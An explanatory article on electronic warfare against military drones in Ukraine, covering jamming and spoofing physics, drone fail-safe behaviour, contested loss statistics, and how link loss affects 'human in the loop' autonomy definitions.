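# Electronic Warfare Against Drones and the Human in the Loop

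## How drones are controlled and what "human in the loop" means

Electronic warfare is the military use of radio and other electromagnetic energy to sense, disrupt or protect systems that depend on it. Against drones, it usually means breaking the radio link between the aircraft and its pilot, or feeding the aircraft a false position. Both sides in the war in Ukraine do this on a large scale, and both have responded by moving work from the pilot to software on board. This shift has drawn lawyers and ethicists into a subject that used to be for radio engineers. A weapon has a "human in the loop" if it attacks only targets that a human has selected or approved, and a pilot who has lost contact with a drone can no longer select or approve new targets for it.

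### What a drone depends on

A typical small military drone has two radio links, a control link that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and a video link that carries pictures back. They usually run on different frequencies. Jamming means sending radio energy into a receiver so that it cannot read the signal it needs, so a jammer's signal has to reach the drone to block the control link and the receiver near the pilot to block the video link. A pilot can therefore lose the picture while the drone still responds to commands, or keep a clear picture from a drone that has stopped responding.

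A third radio signal comes from navigation satellites, and the drone only receives it. An onboard receiver calculates the drone's position by comparing the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites, which may belong to the American GPS or to its Russian, European or Chinese counterparts.

The remaining parts need no radio. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure how the drone is turning and speeding up, a barometer gives its height, and one or more cameras film the ground. The autopilot, a small computer, reads the motion sensors hundreds of times a second and sets the speed of each motor. A quadcopter cannot stay level without it, so software does part of the flying even when a pilot is steering. In principle the autopilot could also track position from the accelerations measured since take-off, but the errors accumulate, and with cheap sensors the estimate soon becomes too inaccurate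 to use. The autopilot also stores instructions for when the radio link is lost, typically to hover, land or fly back to the launch point. Flying back normally requires satellite navigation, so a drone that loses both signals at once may drift until it comes down.

Four kinds of drone recur in the evidence, and they depend on these parts in very different ways. A reconnaissance drone carries a camera over enemy positions so that its crew can use the live video to find targets and correct artillery fire. It is of little use without a video link. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small aircraft, usually a quadcopter descended from racing drones, that the pilot flies using the view from its camera, often into a target with an explosive charge. In its simplest form, it needs both the control and video links almost continuously until impact, and it may have no satellite navigation.

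A one-way attack drone flies to a target and destroys itself when it strikes. Strictly, the term includes armed FPVs, but people usually use it for drones with a much longer range, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia launches at Ukrainian cities hundreds of kilometres away. The basic Shahed has no pilot and therefore no control link to jam. Its crew enters the target's coordinates before launch, and satellite navigation and motion sensors guide it there. Interceptor drones, which crews use to destroy other drones in the air, are the newest of the four. Pilots fly many of them by video, much as they fly an FPV, but the target may be moving at close to 200 kilometres an hour.

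### Attack, protection and support

American doctrine divides electronic warfare into three branches, defined most fully in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020). Electronic support means finding, identifying and locating transmissions for immediate use. Signals intelligence often uses the same equipment and differs mainly in who orders the collection and why. Electronic attack uses electromagnetic energy, or missiles that home on a transmitter, to degrade or destroy the enemy's ability to fight. Electronic protection keeps one's own equipment working through interference, whatever its source.

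All three can happen within a few hundred metres of each other in a drone fight. A soldier who picks up a drone's video signal on a handheld receiver is doing electronic support. Using a jammer on the roof of a truck is electronic attack, and so is spoofing, which means sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as real. Switching a drone's radio between frequencies so that the jammer cannot stay on its signal is electronic protection. Electronic support provides information for the other two, as the Association of Old Crows' *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026) notes. A jamming crew has to know which frequencies the enemy is using, and a drone crew has to know which ones the enemy is jamming.

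Doctrine classes the truck's jamming as electronic attack, although its crew only wants to survive the drive and most people would call that protection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that people often confuse defensive electronic attack with electronic protection, and they separate the two by the kind of threat. Electronic protection guards against the effects of jamming and interference, while defensive electronic attack guards mainly against lethal weapons by denying the enemy the spectrum needed to aim, guide or trigger them. Offensive electronic attack supports one's own operation, for example by jamming radars and command systems or by firing missiles at air-defence radars. Some cases can fit both the defensive and offensive categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) on electronic warfare gives the example of jamming a radar so that friendly forces can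 get through defended airspace, which protects those forces during what may well be an attack.

Here, "defensive" and "offensive" have a narrower sense that suits drones. Defensive electronic warfare means disrupting drones that are already attacking or watching one's own forces. Offensive electronic warfare means disrupting enemy drones, operators or jammers before they act, to open the way for one's own attack. The two differ in timing and purpose, but the same jammer can often do both.

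### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a human has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

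These phrases are used mostly in academic discussion, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The U.S. Department of Defense sets out its own terms in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). In 2026, the White House told the department to review the directive. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons matches the two sets of terms as follows.

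| Common phrase | Pentagon category | Who or what selects the target | What the operator can do after activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | The operator | Varies with the weapon; sometimes nothing |
| Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Step in and end the attack |
| Human out of the loop | Autonomous | The weapon | Nothing further required, and perhaps nothing possible |

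Under the directive, operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, although the table may suggest they are a separate level. A drone that picks its own targets is therefore autonomous even if a person watches it the whole time and can stop it.

The semi-autonomous category is also broader than its name suggests. Software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot, and steer the weapon through the last part of its flight (terminal guidance). A human is still in the loop, even with a "fire and forget" missile, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The operator may make that decision well before the explosion and have no chance to reconsider it. Somebody on the loop, who selected nothing, may be better able to stop an attack than somebody in the loop who has already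 selected a target and launched a missile.

The operator may select a group instead of a single target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that used to belong to the formation. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided missiles. This exclusion seems to cover ordinary FPV drones too, even though their pilots are fully in the loop in the everyday sense.

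A weapon may be able to do more on its own than its users let it do. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. STM, the Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu-2, describes precision strikes with the drone as wholly a human operator's job. But a 2021 United Nations report on the war in Libya described its possible use against convoys and retreating troops without a data connection to any operator, and some analysts concluded that it had worked as a fully autonomous weapon. STM disputes this. Whether the drone acted autonomously depends on the software settings and orders in force at the time, which an inspection of the airframe would not reveal.

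In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) call the Pentagon's definition the "standard view". It classes a weapon as autonomous if it has autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and engaging targets. They find much the same idea at the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. A UN expert group agreed on a similar definition in 2026, but added that the engagement results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood object that the standard view is too broad, since it includes missile-defence systems, radar-homing missiles and even landmines, many of them decades old. Stricter definitions have a worse problem. Britain's defence ministry used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing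 any. The standard view works better for drones because it at least covers existing weapons.

### Four tasks in one flight

A drone strike involves at least four tasks: flying the aircraft, navigating to the right area, choosing a target, and deciding to strike it. Engineers can automate any of these without the others, so a drone's autonomy is not a single quantity, although people often speak of it as one.

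In a hypothetical but typical attack, a crew in a cellar launches an FPV drone towards a road six kilometres away. The pilot moves the sticks and the autopilot turns each movement into motor speeds, so pilot and software share the flying from the start. The pilot navigates by eye, following a tree line on the video, though a drone with satellite navigation could have flown to a point on a map by itself. Over the road, recognition software draws boxes around two vehicles, and the pilot chooses a target by putting the cursor on one of them, a truck. The pilot waits a few seconds to look for military markings, finds them, and decides to strike by pressing a button. Terminal guidance then keeps the truck in the centre of the picture and steers the drone down the last 400 metres, even if the drone loses its link to the pilot.

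By the definitions above, this is a semi-autonomous weapon with a human in the loop, even though nobody steered it at the end. With different software, the same drone could pick the truck itself and attack after ten seconds unless the pilot objects, which would put the pilot on the loop rather than in it. If an enemy jammer breaks the control link during those ten seconds, the pilot's objection can't reach the drone. Unless the software calls off the attack when contact drops, the human is then out of the loop, even though the drone, its code and the truck haven't changed.

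A Shahed, by contrast, flies and navigates for hours without human help, but people choose the coordinates and decide on the strike before launch. The Pentagon's categories depend on who selects the target, so by that measure a Shahed is less autonomous than a quadcopter that crosses one field and selects its own target. The V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, reportedly automates all four tasks. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and Just Security cites reports that it can find, select and engage a target without an operator, even where jamming prevents radio control.

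Jamming is a large part of the reason for building autonomous weapons. An operator usually needs a radio link to influence a drone in flight (some FPV drones trail an optical fibre instead), so cutting that link also removes human control. Atherton (2018), in *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare*, made this connection before the full-scale war in Ukraine. He wrote that American drone strikes had been possible only because the sky was empty of hostile aircraft and the spectrum free of interference, and that without those conditions drones would have to operate with minimal human control. The Congressional Research Service also gives a military reason for autonomous weapons, which is that they could operate where communications are poor or absent.

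Successful jamming stops the strike if a person was steering the drone, but it also disconnects the only person who could have cancelled the strike. The drone may then fall, fly home, continue towards the truck the pilot marked, or start searching for another target. Which of these it does depends largely on the software loaded before take-off.

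## How jamming and spoofing stop a drone

A jammer has to transmit on the right frequency while the drone is within range, so somebody usually has to notice the drone first. *Reducing Asymmetry in Countering Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Thiessen, Van Bossuyt and Hale, 2022) uses a common four-step chain: detect, track, identify and "mitigate" the drone, which often means jamming it. The sensing takes the most complex signal processing, because a small drone gives off little energy and can look like a bird.

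### Finding the drone

Much of the public information about this contest comes from people who take part in it. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a 2026 study for the Australian Army, drew on 38 interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, Ukrainian makers of drones and counter-drone equipment, and Australian officials and specialists. The interviews lasted up to an hour each and were semi-structured, so Molloy could follow up on answers. Molloy then coded the transcripts by theme and looked for recurring patterns. This method is good at showing how crews use their equipment and what worries them, but it can't measure what share of drones a jammer stops. No Russians took part, and some of the participants make the kind of equipment they were describing.

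Radar can find a drone that transmits nothing, but the radar has to transmit. One of Molloy's participants said that at the line of contact anything that emits "lights up" and gets hit. Soldiers there rely more on portable receivers that pick up the drone's signals, mainly its video. The drone may also send telemetry, which is data such as its position, battery level and sensor readings (Rout and Kumar, 2025, *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*). When the receiver gives a warning, the soldiers take cover or switch on a jammer.

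If the pilot's video is analogue, they can also watch it by tuning a receiver to the same frequency, and see where the drone is heading. Digital video is much harder to intercept, especially when the radio keeps changing frequency.

The soldiers then need to know whose drone it is. When the defence magazine ESD interviewed the head of the Ukrainian electronic warfare company Infozahyst in May 2025, another company representative described reading the hardware address in a drone's transmissions and looking it up in a list of Ukrainian drones. Mistakes are common enough that "the only thing worse than enemy EW is friendly EW" is a joke at the front, according to a participant in Molloy's study.

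### The jamming-to-signal ratio

Whether jamming works depends on how strong the two signals are when they reach the receiver. The jamming-to-signal ratio, or J/S, is the jammer's power at the receiver divided by the wanted signal's power there. In free space a radio signal spreads out over an ever larger sphere, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. If both sides have equal antennas, the ratio at the drone's control receiver is:

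J/S = (jammer power / operator power) × (operator distance / jammer distance)²

Both distances are measured to the drone.

Suppose an operator transmits 1 watt from 5 km away and a jammer transmits 10 watts from 1 km away. The jammer's power advantage is a factor of 10, and being 5 times closer adds a factor of 25, because the distance ratio is squared, so J/S is 250. The jammer's position contributes more than its power. Thiessen and colleagues distinguish "stand-off" jammers, which stay among friendly forces and need a lot of power because of the distance, from "stand-in" jammers, which someone or something must carry close to the target.

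If jamming succeeds whenever J/S is 1 or more, the 10-watt jammer has a range of 5 × √10, or about 16 km, with the operator still 5 km from the drone. The threshold of 1 is a simplification, because a robust digital control link can work through noise stronger than its own signal, while an analogue picture begins to break up when the noise is still well below the signal.

The formula also assumes a clear path and equal antennas, but at the front both assumptions are often false. A directional antenna that concentrates ten times as much power towards the drone raises J/S tenfold and the jammer's reach about threefold, but the jamming crew has to know where to point it. The drone's operator can cancel this gain by pointing an equally directional antenna at the drone. Directional antennas also help the crew avoid jamming friendly radios nearby.

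Terrain can help either side. A ridge between the jammer and the drone shields the drone, while a ridge between the operator and the drone weakens the commands, so even a distant jammer may drown them out. Close to the ground, where reflections partly cancel the direct signal, received power often falls at a rate closer to the fourth power of distance than the square. This favours the transmitter nearer the drone, which is usually the jammer in the last part of an attack.

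Infozahyst's chief executive, Iaroslav Kalinin, told ESD that the zone of intense drone activity is "a line of radio horizon", meaning that it ends where the ground blocks the pilots' signal. An FPV drone that dives behind a tree line can lose its link even with no jammer nearby. Jamming looks much the same on the pilot's screen, so it is hard to count jammed drones afterwards.

### Frequency hopping and gaps in coverage

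The operator's main defence is frequency hopping. The radios at both ends change channel many times a second, following a shared sequence. A jammer without the sequence can cover all the channels at once, but it then has to divide its power among them.

If the link in the example hops over 80 channels, the jammer puts only an eightieth of its 10 watts into each channel, while the operator puts the full watt into whichever channel is in use. J/S falls from 250 to about 3. The jammer still overpowers the signal at 1 km, but its range shrinks from about 16 km to 1.8 km. To restore that range through power alone, it would need 80 times as much, or 800 watts.

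If the drone flies straight from the operator towards the jammer, 6 km away, J/S reaches 1 after about 1.4 km without hopping, and the drone barely leaves its own lines. With hopping, this happens after about 4.4 km, when the drone has less than 1.6 km to go. The jammer still breaks the link, but at 60 km/h the drone would have to fly without the link for only about a minute and a half to reach the target.

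| | No hopping | Hopping over 80 channels |
|---|---|---|
| J/S with the jammer 1 km from the drone | 250 | about 3 |
| Jammer's reach, operator 5 km from the drone | about 16 km | about 1.8 km |
| Distance flown before the link fails, operator and jammer 6 km apart | about 1.4 km | about 4.4 km |

A jammer can avoid spreading its power so thinly by following the hops. It has to detect each new transmission, decide whether it belongs to the right drone, and jam it before the radio moves on. Thiessen and colleagues call this the most efficient way to jam a hopping link, but it requires detailed knowledge of the signal and has to happen within milliseconds. They also note that jamming 30% of a voice transmission is enough to degrade it, so the jammer doesn't have to block everything. Drone commands can tolerate more loss than speech, though, because the radio repeats them many times a second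 and a pilot can often manage with some missing.

Hopping between frequencies within a band weakens the effect of jamming, while moving to a band the jammer doesn't cover avoids it altogether. Molloy finds that FPV control links worked mainly in two bands in 2023 but spread across a far wider range over 2024 and 2025. Defenders now need many more jammers to cover that range and don't have enough, which leaves persistent gaps along the front. Soldiers beside a working jammer may have no protection against a drone on an unusual frequency, and they may not know it, because a detector can also miss a band it wasn't built for.

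One response is equipment that finds the frequency a drone is using and jams only that, which Molloy's study calls "smart EW". It needs less power than jamming the whole range and interferes less with friendly radios. Only a small part of the industry was moving that way by mid-2026, and the equipment's performance is limited by its detector. Neither kind of jamming works against drones controlled through an optical fibre, because they have no radio link to jam.

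### Why the picture often fails first

On distance alone, video should be harder to jam than the control link, because the jamming signal has to reach the operator's receiver, perhaps kilometres behind the front. In the same straight-line arrangement, the drone is 5 km from the operator and the jammer is 1 km beyond the drone. If the drone sends its video at 1 watt, J/S at the operator's receiver is 10 × (5/6)², or about 7, compared with 250 at the drone for the same jammer. A hill in front of the operator's antenna would reduce the ratio there further.

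Crews nevertheless describe video as more vulnerable than the control signal. Steering commands contain little data, so a radio can repeat them and spread them over many channels. Video needs a wide channel all the time, and an analogue transmitter normally stays on one frequency, where it is easy to find. The video signal also weakens as the drone flies away from the operator, while the jamming at the operator's receiver stays constant.

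*Eyewitness to war* describes a visit by Schwennesen's team to a Ukrainian drone unit's workshop in January 2026. The team found that Ukrainian control links had held up remarkably well against Russian jamming, but that video remained an acute weakness for both sides. Russian jammers on high ground well behind the front scanned for video signals. An engineer said the Russians were trying to blind the pilot by filling the screen with "snow", not to take over the drone. This is one capable unit's experience, and others may have worse radios, but it fits the difference between control and video signals.

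Digital video resists interference better than analogue but costs more and adds delay. Schwennesen writes that the difference between a delay of 20 milliseconds and one of 100 can decide an attack. A drone flying at 60 km/h moves about 30 centimetres in 20 milliseconds and 1.7 metres in 100, which is enough to miss a hatch or a doorway. Most frontline FPV crews still used analogue video at the time of the visit, though they knew it was easier to jam.

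### Satellite navigation and spoofing

Signals from navigation satellites are easy to jam because the satellites are so far away. A GPS satellite orbits about 20,000 km up, and towards the Earth its signal is about as strong as that of a 500-watt transmitter radiating equally in all directions. By the same formula, a 10-watt jammer 1 km from a drone produces a J/S of around 8 million. A receiver can use the code in the satellite's signal to pick it out from noise a thousand times stronger, but not millions of times stronger. Schwennesen's team found that crews near the front assume satellite navigation won't work, and that short-range FPV drones often don't carry a receiver for it.

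A drone that loses the satellite signal can detect the loss and fall back on its motion sensors or its pilot. A spoofed drone gets no such warning, because its receiver calculates a position from signals that imitate the satellites'. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) explains that a drone may accept a false signal only slightly stronger than the real one. Encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate.

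If a false signal places the drone 2 km east of its real position, the autopilot steers 2 km west to correct, and everything on board appears normal. A defender can use this to pull an attack drone away from a power station without taking over its controls. The drone still has its warhead and will come down somewhere else, which raises questions of liability.

Shrestha and colleagues cite Iran's 2011 capture of an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone as a case in which an attacker used jamming and spoofing together to force a landing. That is Iran's account, which American officials disputed. Spoofing may also be more limited than the survey's phrase "slightly higher power" suggests. A drone that compares its satellite position with its motion sensors should detect a false signal if its position suddenly jumps 50 km, but many cheap drones don't make this check.

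A controlled reception pattern antenna (CRPA) helps against both jamming and spoofing. It is a group of small antennas whose signals a processor combines. A radio wave reaches each antenna at a slightly different time, depending on the direction it comes from. The processor can adjust the timing and strength of each antenna's signal so that, when it adds them together, interference from one direction nearly cancels out while signals from the rest of the sky still come through.

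An antenna with several elements can block signals from particular directions. This works against jamming because most jammers are on or near the ground and the satellites are overhead. It also works against spoofing because a single spoofer sends all its imitation satellite signals from one place, whereas real ones come from across the sky. In principle, an antenna with four elements can block three sources of interference and one with sixteen can block fifteen, but in practice sources close to each other are hard to separate and the blocking is never perfect.

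Russia has fitted such antennas to its Shaheds and kept enlarging them. According to Molloy, they often had four to six channels in 2023, and by 2026 most had at least twelve and some had sixteen. Schwennesen notes that these antennas are expensive and need a lot of processing, so they make more sense on a long-range drone than on an FPV costing a few hundred dollars. They also don't protect the control or video link.

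### What a drone does when its link fails

Jamming leaves most drones undamaged, and the autopilot keeps working. If the signal does not return after a short wait, the autopilot follows its stored instructions. The Economist reported early in the full-scale war that a jammed drone may return to the last place where it had a signal, try to land softly, or crash. Shrestha and colleagues write that emergency procedures may also include deleting sensitive flight data. Military crews have more options, depending on what still works on board.

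| What the drone does | What it needs | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts its motors and falls | Nothing | A live charge may be left on the ground |
| Keeps its last course | Motion sensors | It may still hit a large target that was straight ahead |
| Hovers | Motion sensors, and satellite navigation or a downward camera to stay in place | The link returns or the battery runs out |
| Lands | An estimate of its height | The enemy may recover it |
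| Flies back towards its crew | Usually satellite navigation | The pilot may regain control, or the enemy may follow it home |
| Continues on a stored route | Satellite navigation, or motion sensors with growing error | It may reach the target or miss by kilometres |
| Completes the attack | Terminal guidance | Nobody can call it off |

If a jammer cuts the control link while a spoofer supplies a false position, a drone programmed to fly home will head for the wrong place.

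A mission can also continue after a link fails. Molloy describes cheap Russian fixed-wing drones, called Molniya, that carry a smaller FPV drone to a release point. Even if electronic warfare suppresses the Molniya there, the FPV can take off from it and continue to the target. A jamming crew that sees the Molniya come down might reasonably think it has stopped the attack.

### How many drones jamming stops

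No reliable public figure exists for the share of FPV drones that jamming defeats. The most dramatic claim comes from a Russian counter-drone unit near Bakhmut, which told the newspaper *Izvestia* that 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. EurAsian Times' undated *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks* repeats the claim and attributes all the failures to jamming in its headline, but the article also blames distance and terrain. The unit was describing its own success and had no obvious way of knowing how many drones the Ukrainians had launched.

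The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, made a more careful early estimate. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*, RUSI researchers in 2023 put Ukrainian losses at about 10,000 drones a month and counted at least one major Russian jamming system for every 10 km of front. The 10,000 includes drones of every kind lost for any reason, and it can't be converted into a loss rate without the number of flights.

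The evidence is better for one-way attack drones, because Ukraine's air force tracks them across the country and reports on each raid. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* reports a finding by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, for October and November 2024. The 45% figure is the clearest available for electronic warfare alone, and it suggests that jamming and spoofing, at their best, could account for the loss of nearly half of a Russian drone force.

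The 45% figure needs some care, though. Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2024) explains that "lost" means a drone didn't reach its intended target, and the count mixes Shaheds with decoys. Russia sends decoys to waste Ukrainian ammunition, so they have no target in the ordinary sense. A decoy that flew until its fuel ran out could look just like a drone that spoofing had sent off course. ISW also relied on reported losses, so the figure comes from one side in the war. It predates most of the improvement in Shahed antennas that Molloy describes, which makes it a poor guide to 2026.

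The more recent Ukrainian figures are larger and more detailed, but they no longer separate jamming from other causes. *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (NV, 2026) reports that the air force "shot down or jammed" 84% of jet-powered Shaheds on 30 September 2026. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports the General Staff's count for a week in November, when Ukraine shot down 77% of the jets and "neutralized" 91% of other drones. "Neutralized" could include jamming. About 255 jets and about 70 other drones got past the defences.

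The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) gives the largest count, 408,000 hits between January and October, including more than 35,000 on Shahed-type drones. Units record every hit on video, and a government-backed technology group checks it. Because this method is stricter than ISW's, it probably misses much of what jamming and other electronic warfare achieve. An interceptor drone films its own collision, but there is no such footage when a false satellite signal sends a Shahed into an empty field.

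Molloy calls jamming "the most effective way to stop drones mid-flight", without giving a rate. That may well be true for ordinary radio-controlled FPVs, which depend on their links until impact. It is harder to accept for Shaheds in 2026, which the same study reports have become difficult to jam. The study also cites a Ukrainian brigade's estimate that interceptor drones now bring down one in three of the Russian air targets destroyed over Ukraine.

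Russian electronic warfare has had comparable effects on Ukrainian weapons. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* describes a RUSI study, based on Ukrainian armed forces data, in which around 10% of strike drones reached their targets after losses from all causes. The study also covers GMLRS, an American-made rocket that, like a Shahed, steers by satellite navigation and motion sensors. Nearly 70% of these rockets hit their targets in 2022, around 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8% in 2025. RUSI's researchers say electronic warfare played a significant part in defeating weapons of this type, but Russian air defences also learned to shoot the rockets down, and the figures don't separate the two causes.

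Higher speeds may again be making jamming less effective. A drone whose satellite signal is jammed must rely on its motion sensors, and the drift from a steady accelerometer error grows with the square of time. A jet-powered drone that crosses a jammed area in half the time of a propeller drone would pick up only about a quarter of that drift. In October 2026, when jet-powered drones were getting past nearly half of Ukraine's air defences, the country's war leadership set new tasks for electronic warfare (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks*).

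## Defensive jamming and striking first

A jammer that protects a supply truck could also blind the enemy's drones for half an hour while infantry cross a field. The truck crew must wait for a drone to come, but an assault commander chooses the time and place. Most of the differences between defensive and offensive electronic warfare, in what they need, achieve and cost, follow from this.

### Protecting a truck or a city

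Short-range jammers are now ubiquitous on Russian vehicles and fighting positions, along with nets and bar armour, according to a RUSI report summarised in Unmanned Airspace's *RUSI*. The defenders don't need to know where the drone's pilot is. The jammer only has to cover the right frequencies and be on when the drone arrives. If the jamming works, the target survives, but the enemy has lost only one cheap drone, and the drone's crew can launch another within minutes, perhaps on a different frequency.

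Covering an area takes far more equipment. Kyiv now has two large jamming systems, which Ukrainians call domes. One blocks satellite navigation, and the other blocks the radio modems that Russia has been fitting to Shaheds. The modems let an operator on Russian territory look for targets and steer the drone. They form a mesh network, in which each one can relay signals for the others, so losing one path doesn't cut the connection.

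Safronov (2026), in *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications*, reports that all the major Ukrainian makers of electronic warfare equipment worked around the clock on the second dome, and that crews had a few weeks to install antennas at hundreds of sites across the city. The account comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as "Flash" who advises Ukraine's president. He says the dome forced Russia to pause, upgrade its Shaheds and look for other ways to control them. Much of the public information about the latest jammers on both sides also comes from him. He sees captured equipment and hears from many soldiers, but he is also an official of a country at war.

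On 2 December 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs with 29 jet-powered drones, killing nine people and injuring 47. The drones damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy. Beskrestnov explains in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) that jamming domes had blocked satellite navigation and radio control, so the drones fell back on autonomous guidance and hit more or less anywhere in the city. He adds that electronic warfare can't bring down a Shahed or direct it to a particular area.

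If Beskrestnov is right, the domes worked, but people still died because a drone that misses its target in central Kyiv is likely to hit something else. The jamming also cut off the Russian operator and left the choice of target to software. But the hits may not have been as random as he suggests. In October, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reported Beskrestnov's warning that Gerans, the Russian-made Shaheds, could steer towards targets by comparing the ground with stored pictures. Russia could still aim such a drone at a district, or perhaps a building, with both domes running.

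A developer of Lima, a Ukrainian system that jams Shahed navigation, gave Trench Art a more favourable account in 2025, saying that Lima redirected Shaheds away from their targets and had given cities nearly complete protection for months. This is a maker's claim about its own product. Even if it was roughly true in 2025, when more Shaheds depended on satellite navigation, it may no longer be true at the end of 2026.

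Ukraine has a practical reason to keep investing in domes even if they only spoil the enemy's aim. Beskrestnov notes that Ukraine makes all of this jamming equipment itself, while the missiles that work well against Shaheds come from abroad.

### Finding the pilot and blinding the cameras

Offensive electronic warfare starts with listening for enemy signals. An FPV pilot's control transmitter sends commands throughout the flight, so the other side can try to locate it. Two receivers a few kilometres apart each measure the direction of the signal, and the transmitter is roughly where the lines cross. An error of 2 degrees at a distance of 5 km shifts a line by about 175 metres. That is too imprecise to target with a single shell, but it narrows the search to a few houses or a stretch of tree line, where a reconnaissance drone can look for the antenna.

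The drone's video signal is easier to pick up than the control signal, but it reveals only the drone's position. Crews can put the control antenna at the end of a long cable, so that bearings taken on its signal lead to the mast instead of the pilot. A relay drone has a similar effect, because much of the signal the enemy detects then comes from the relay. A crew that controls its drone through optical fibre sends no radio commands.

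A trained crew is much harder to replace than an FPV drone, and killing or displacing the crew stops all the flights it would have made. But neither side seems to publish how many crews it has found by their signals, so the case for this method rests mostly on that reasoning.

Jamming the enemy's reconnaissance drones has better support. Drones provide 86% of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders, according to a figure Molloy cites, so a force that jams them for half an hour also silences much of the artillery. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) describes Russian units around Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, jamming Ukrainian drones while attacking vehicles on Ukrainian supply roads with three to five drones at a time. Russian forces also used fibre-optic drones to knock out Ukrainian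 jammers, and then sent in other FPVs.

The fibre-optic drones could go first because they could fly while both sides were jamming. Once the Ukrainian jammers were gone, cheaper radio-controlled drones could follow.

The institute thinks such combinations helped Russia advance in the summer of 2025, but it relies mainly on accounts from Ukrainian soldiers and officials. Russian drones also gained range and carried better warheads in the same months, and nobody has separated the effect of jamming from the effects of these changes.

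### Hunting the jammers

Ukraine has also hunted jammers, and the best-documented case is the Volna Kupol Garant. Russia built it to disrupt Starlink, the satellite internet service that links many Ukrainian strike drones to their pilots. It consists of several trailers with dish antennas that beam interference at a passing satellite, so that the satellite can't receive signals from ordinary terminals below. According to Beskrestnov, eight dishes can disrupt Starlink over about 20 square kilometres.

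The satellites are hundreds of kilometres up, so the jammer has to transmit at high power, which makes it easy to find. On 14 June 2026, Ukraine's security service and its 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment destroyed a Volna in the south. Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine's drones* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters, reports that as of early July ten systems had been identified and two destroyed, one within hours of detection. A crew commander said his Starlink drones flew without problems as soon as the jammer was hit.

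The trailers can't easily escape once they have revealed their position. Defence Industry Europe's *Russia begins operational use of Volna Kupol Garant electronic warfare system* explains that the crew must switch off the power, disconnect cables and stow the antennas before moving, then set everything up again at the new site.

Satellite images confirmed another loss in August, at a border-guard base in Gelendzhik on Russia's Black Sea coast. Euromaidan Press' *Third one down* (2026) calls it the third recorded in open sources. It also notes that SpaceX restricts its Starlink service to Ukrainian territory, so this jammer probably had little use inside Russia.

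In the 422nd's video of the June strike, the attacking drone keeps a perfect picture until it hits the trailers, as Euromaidan Press' *Russians deploy massive, $1.5M Starlink jammers, Ukrainians are blowing them up* (2026) observes. The drone may not have been using Starlink, or the jammer may not have been affecting it at the time. Either way, the Volna failed to protect itself. But units publish their successes, so we can't tell from the video how many drones lost contact on earlier attempts.

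Analysts in The Insider's *Russia launches mass production of electronic warfare systems to counter Starlink* (2026) doubt that the Volna is worth its price of about $1.5 million. Thomas Withington of RUSI notes that the 20 square kilometres it covers is a circle with a radius of only 2.5 km, which a drone can fly around. Coverage costs $75,000 per square kilometre, and covering 1,000 square kilometres would take at least 50 systems. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian drones at the American research organisation CNA, says the jamming signal turns the system into a "powerful beacon".

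Bendett nevertheless accepts that it has worked on some parts of the front, as does Anton Zemlianyi of the Ukrainian Security and Cooperation Center. Zemlianyi expects Russia to place the jammers near critical sites instead of trying to cover the front. That would answer part of Withington's objection, because a drone that could fly around a jammer on empty steppe can't avoid one parked beside a bridge it has to hit.

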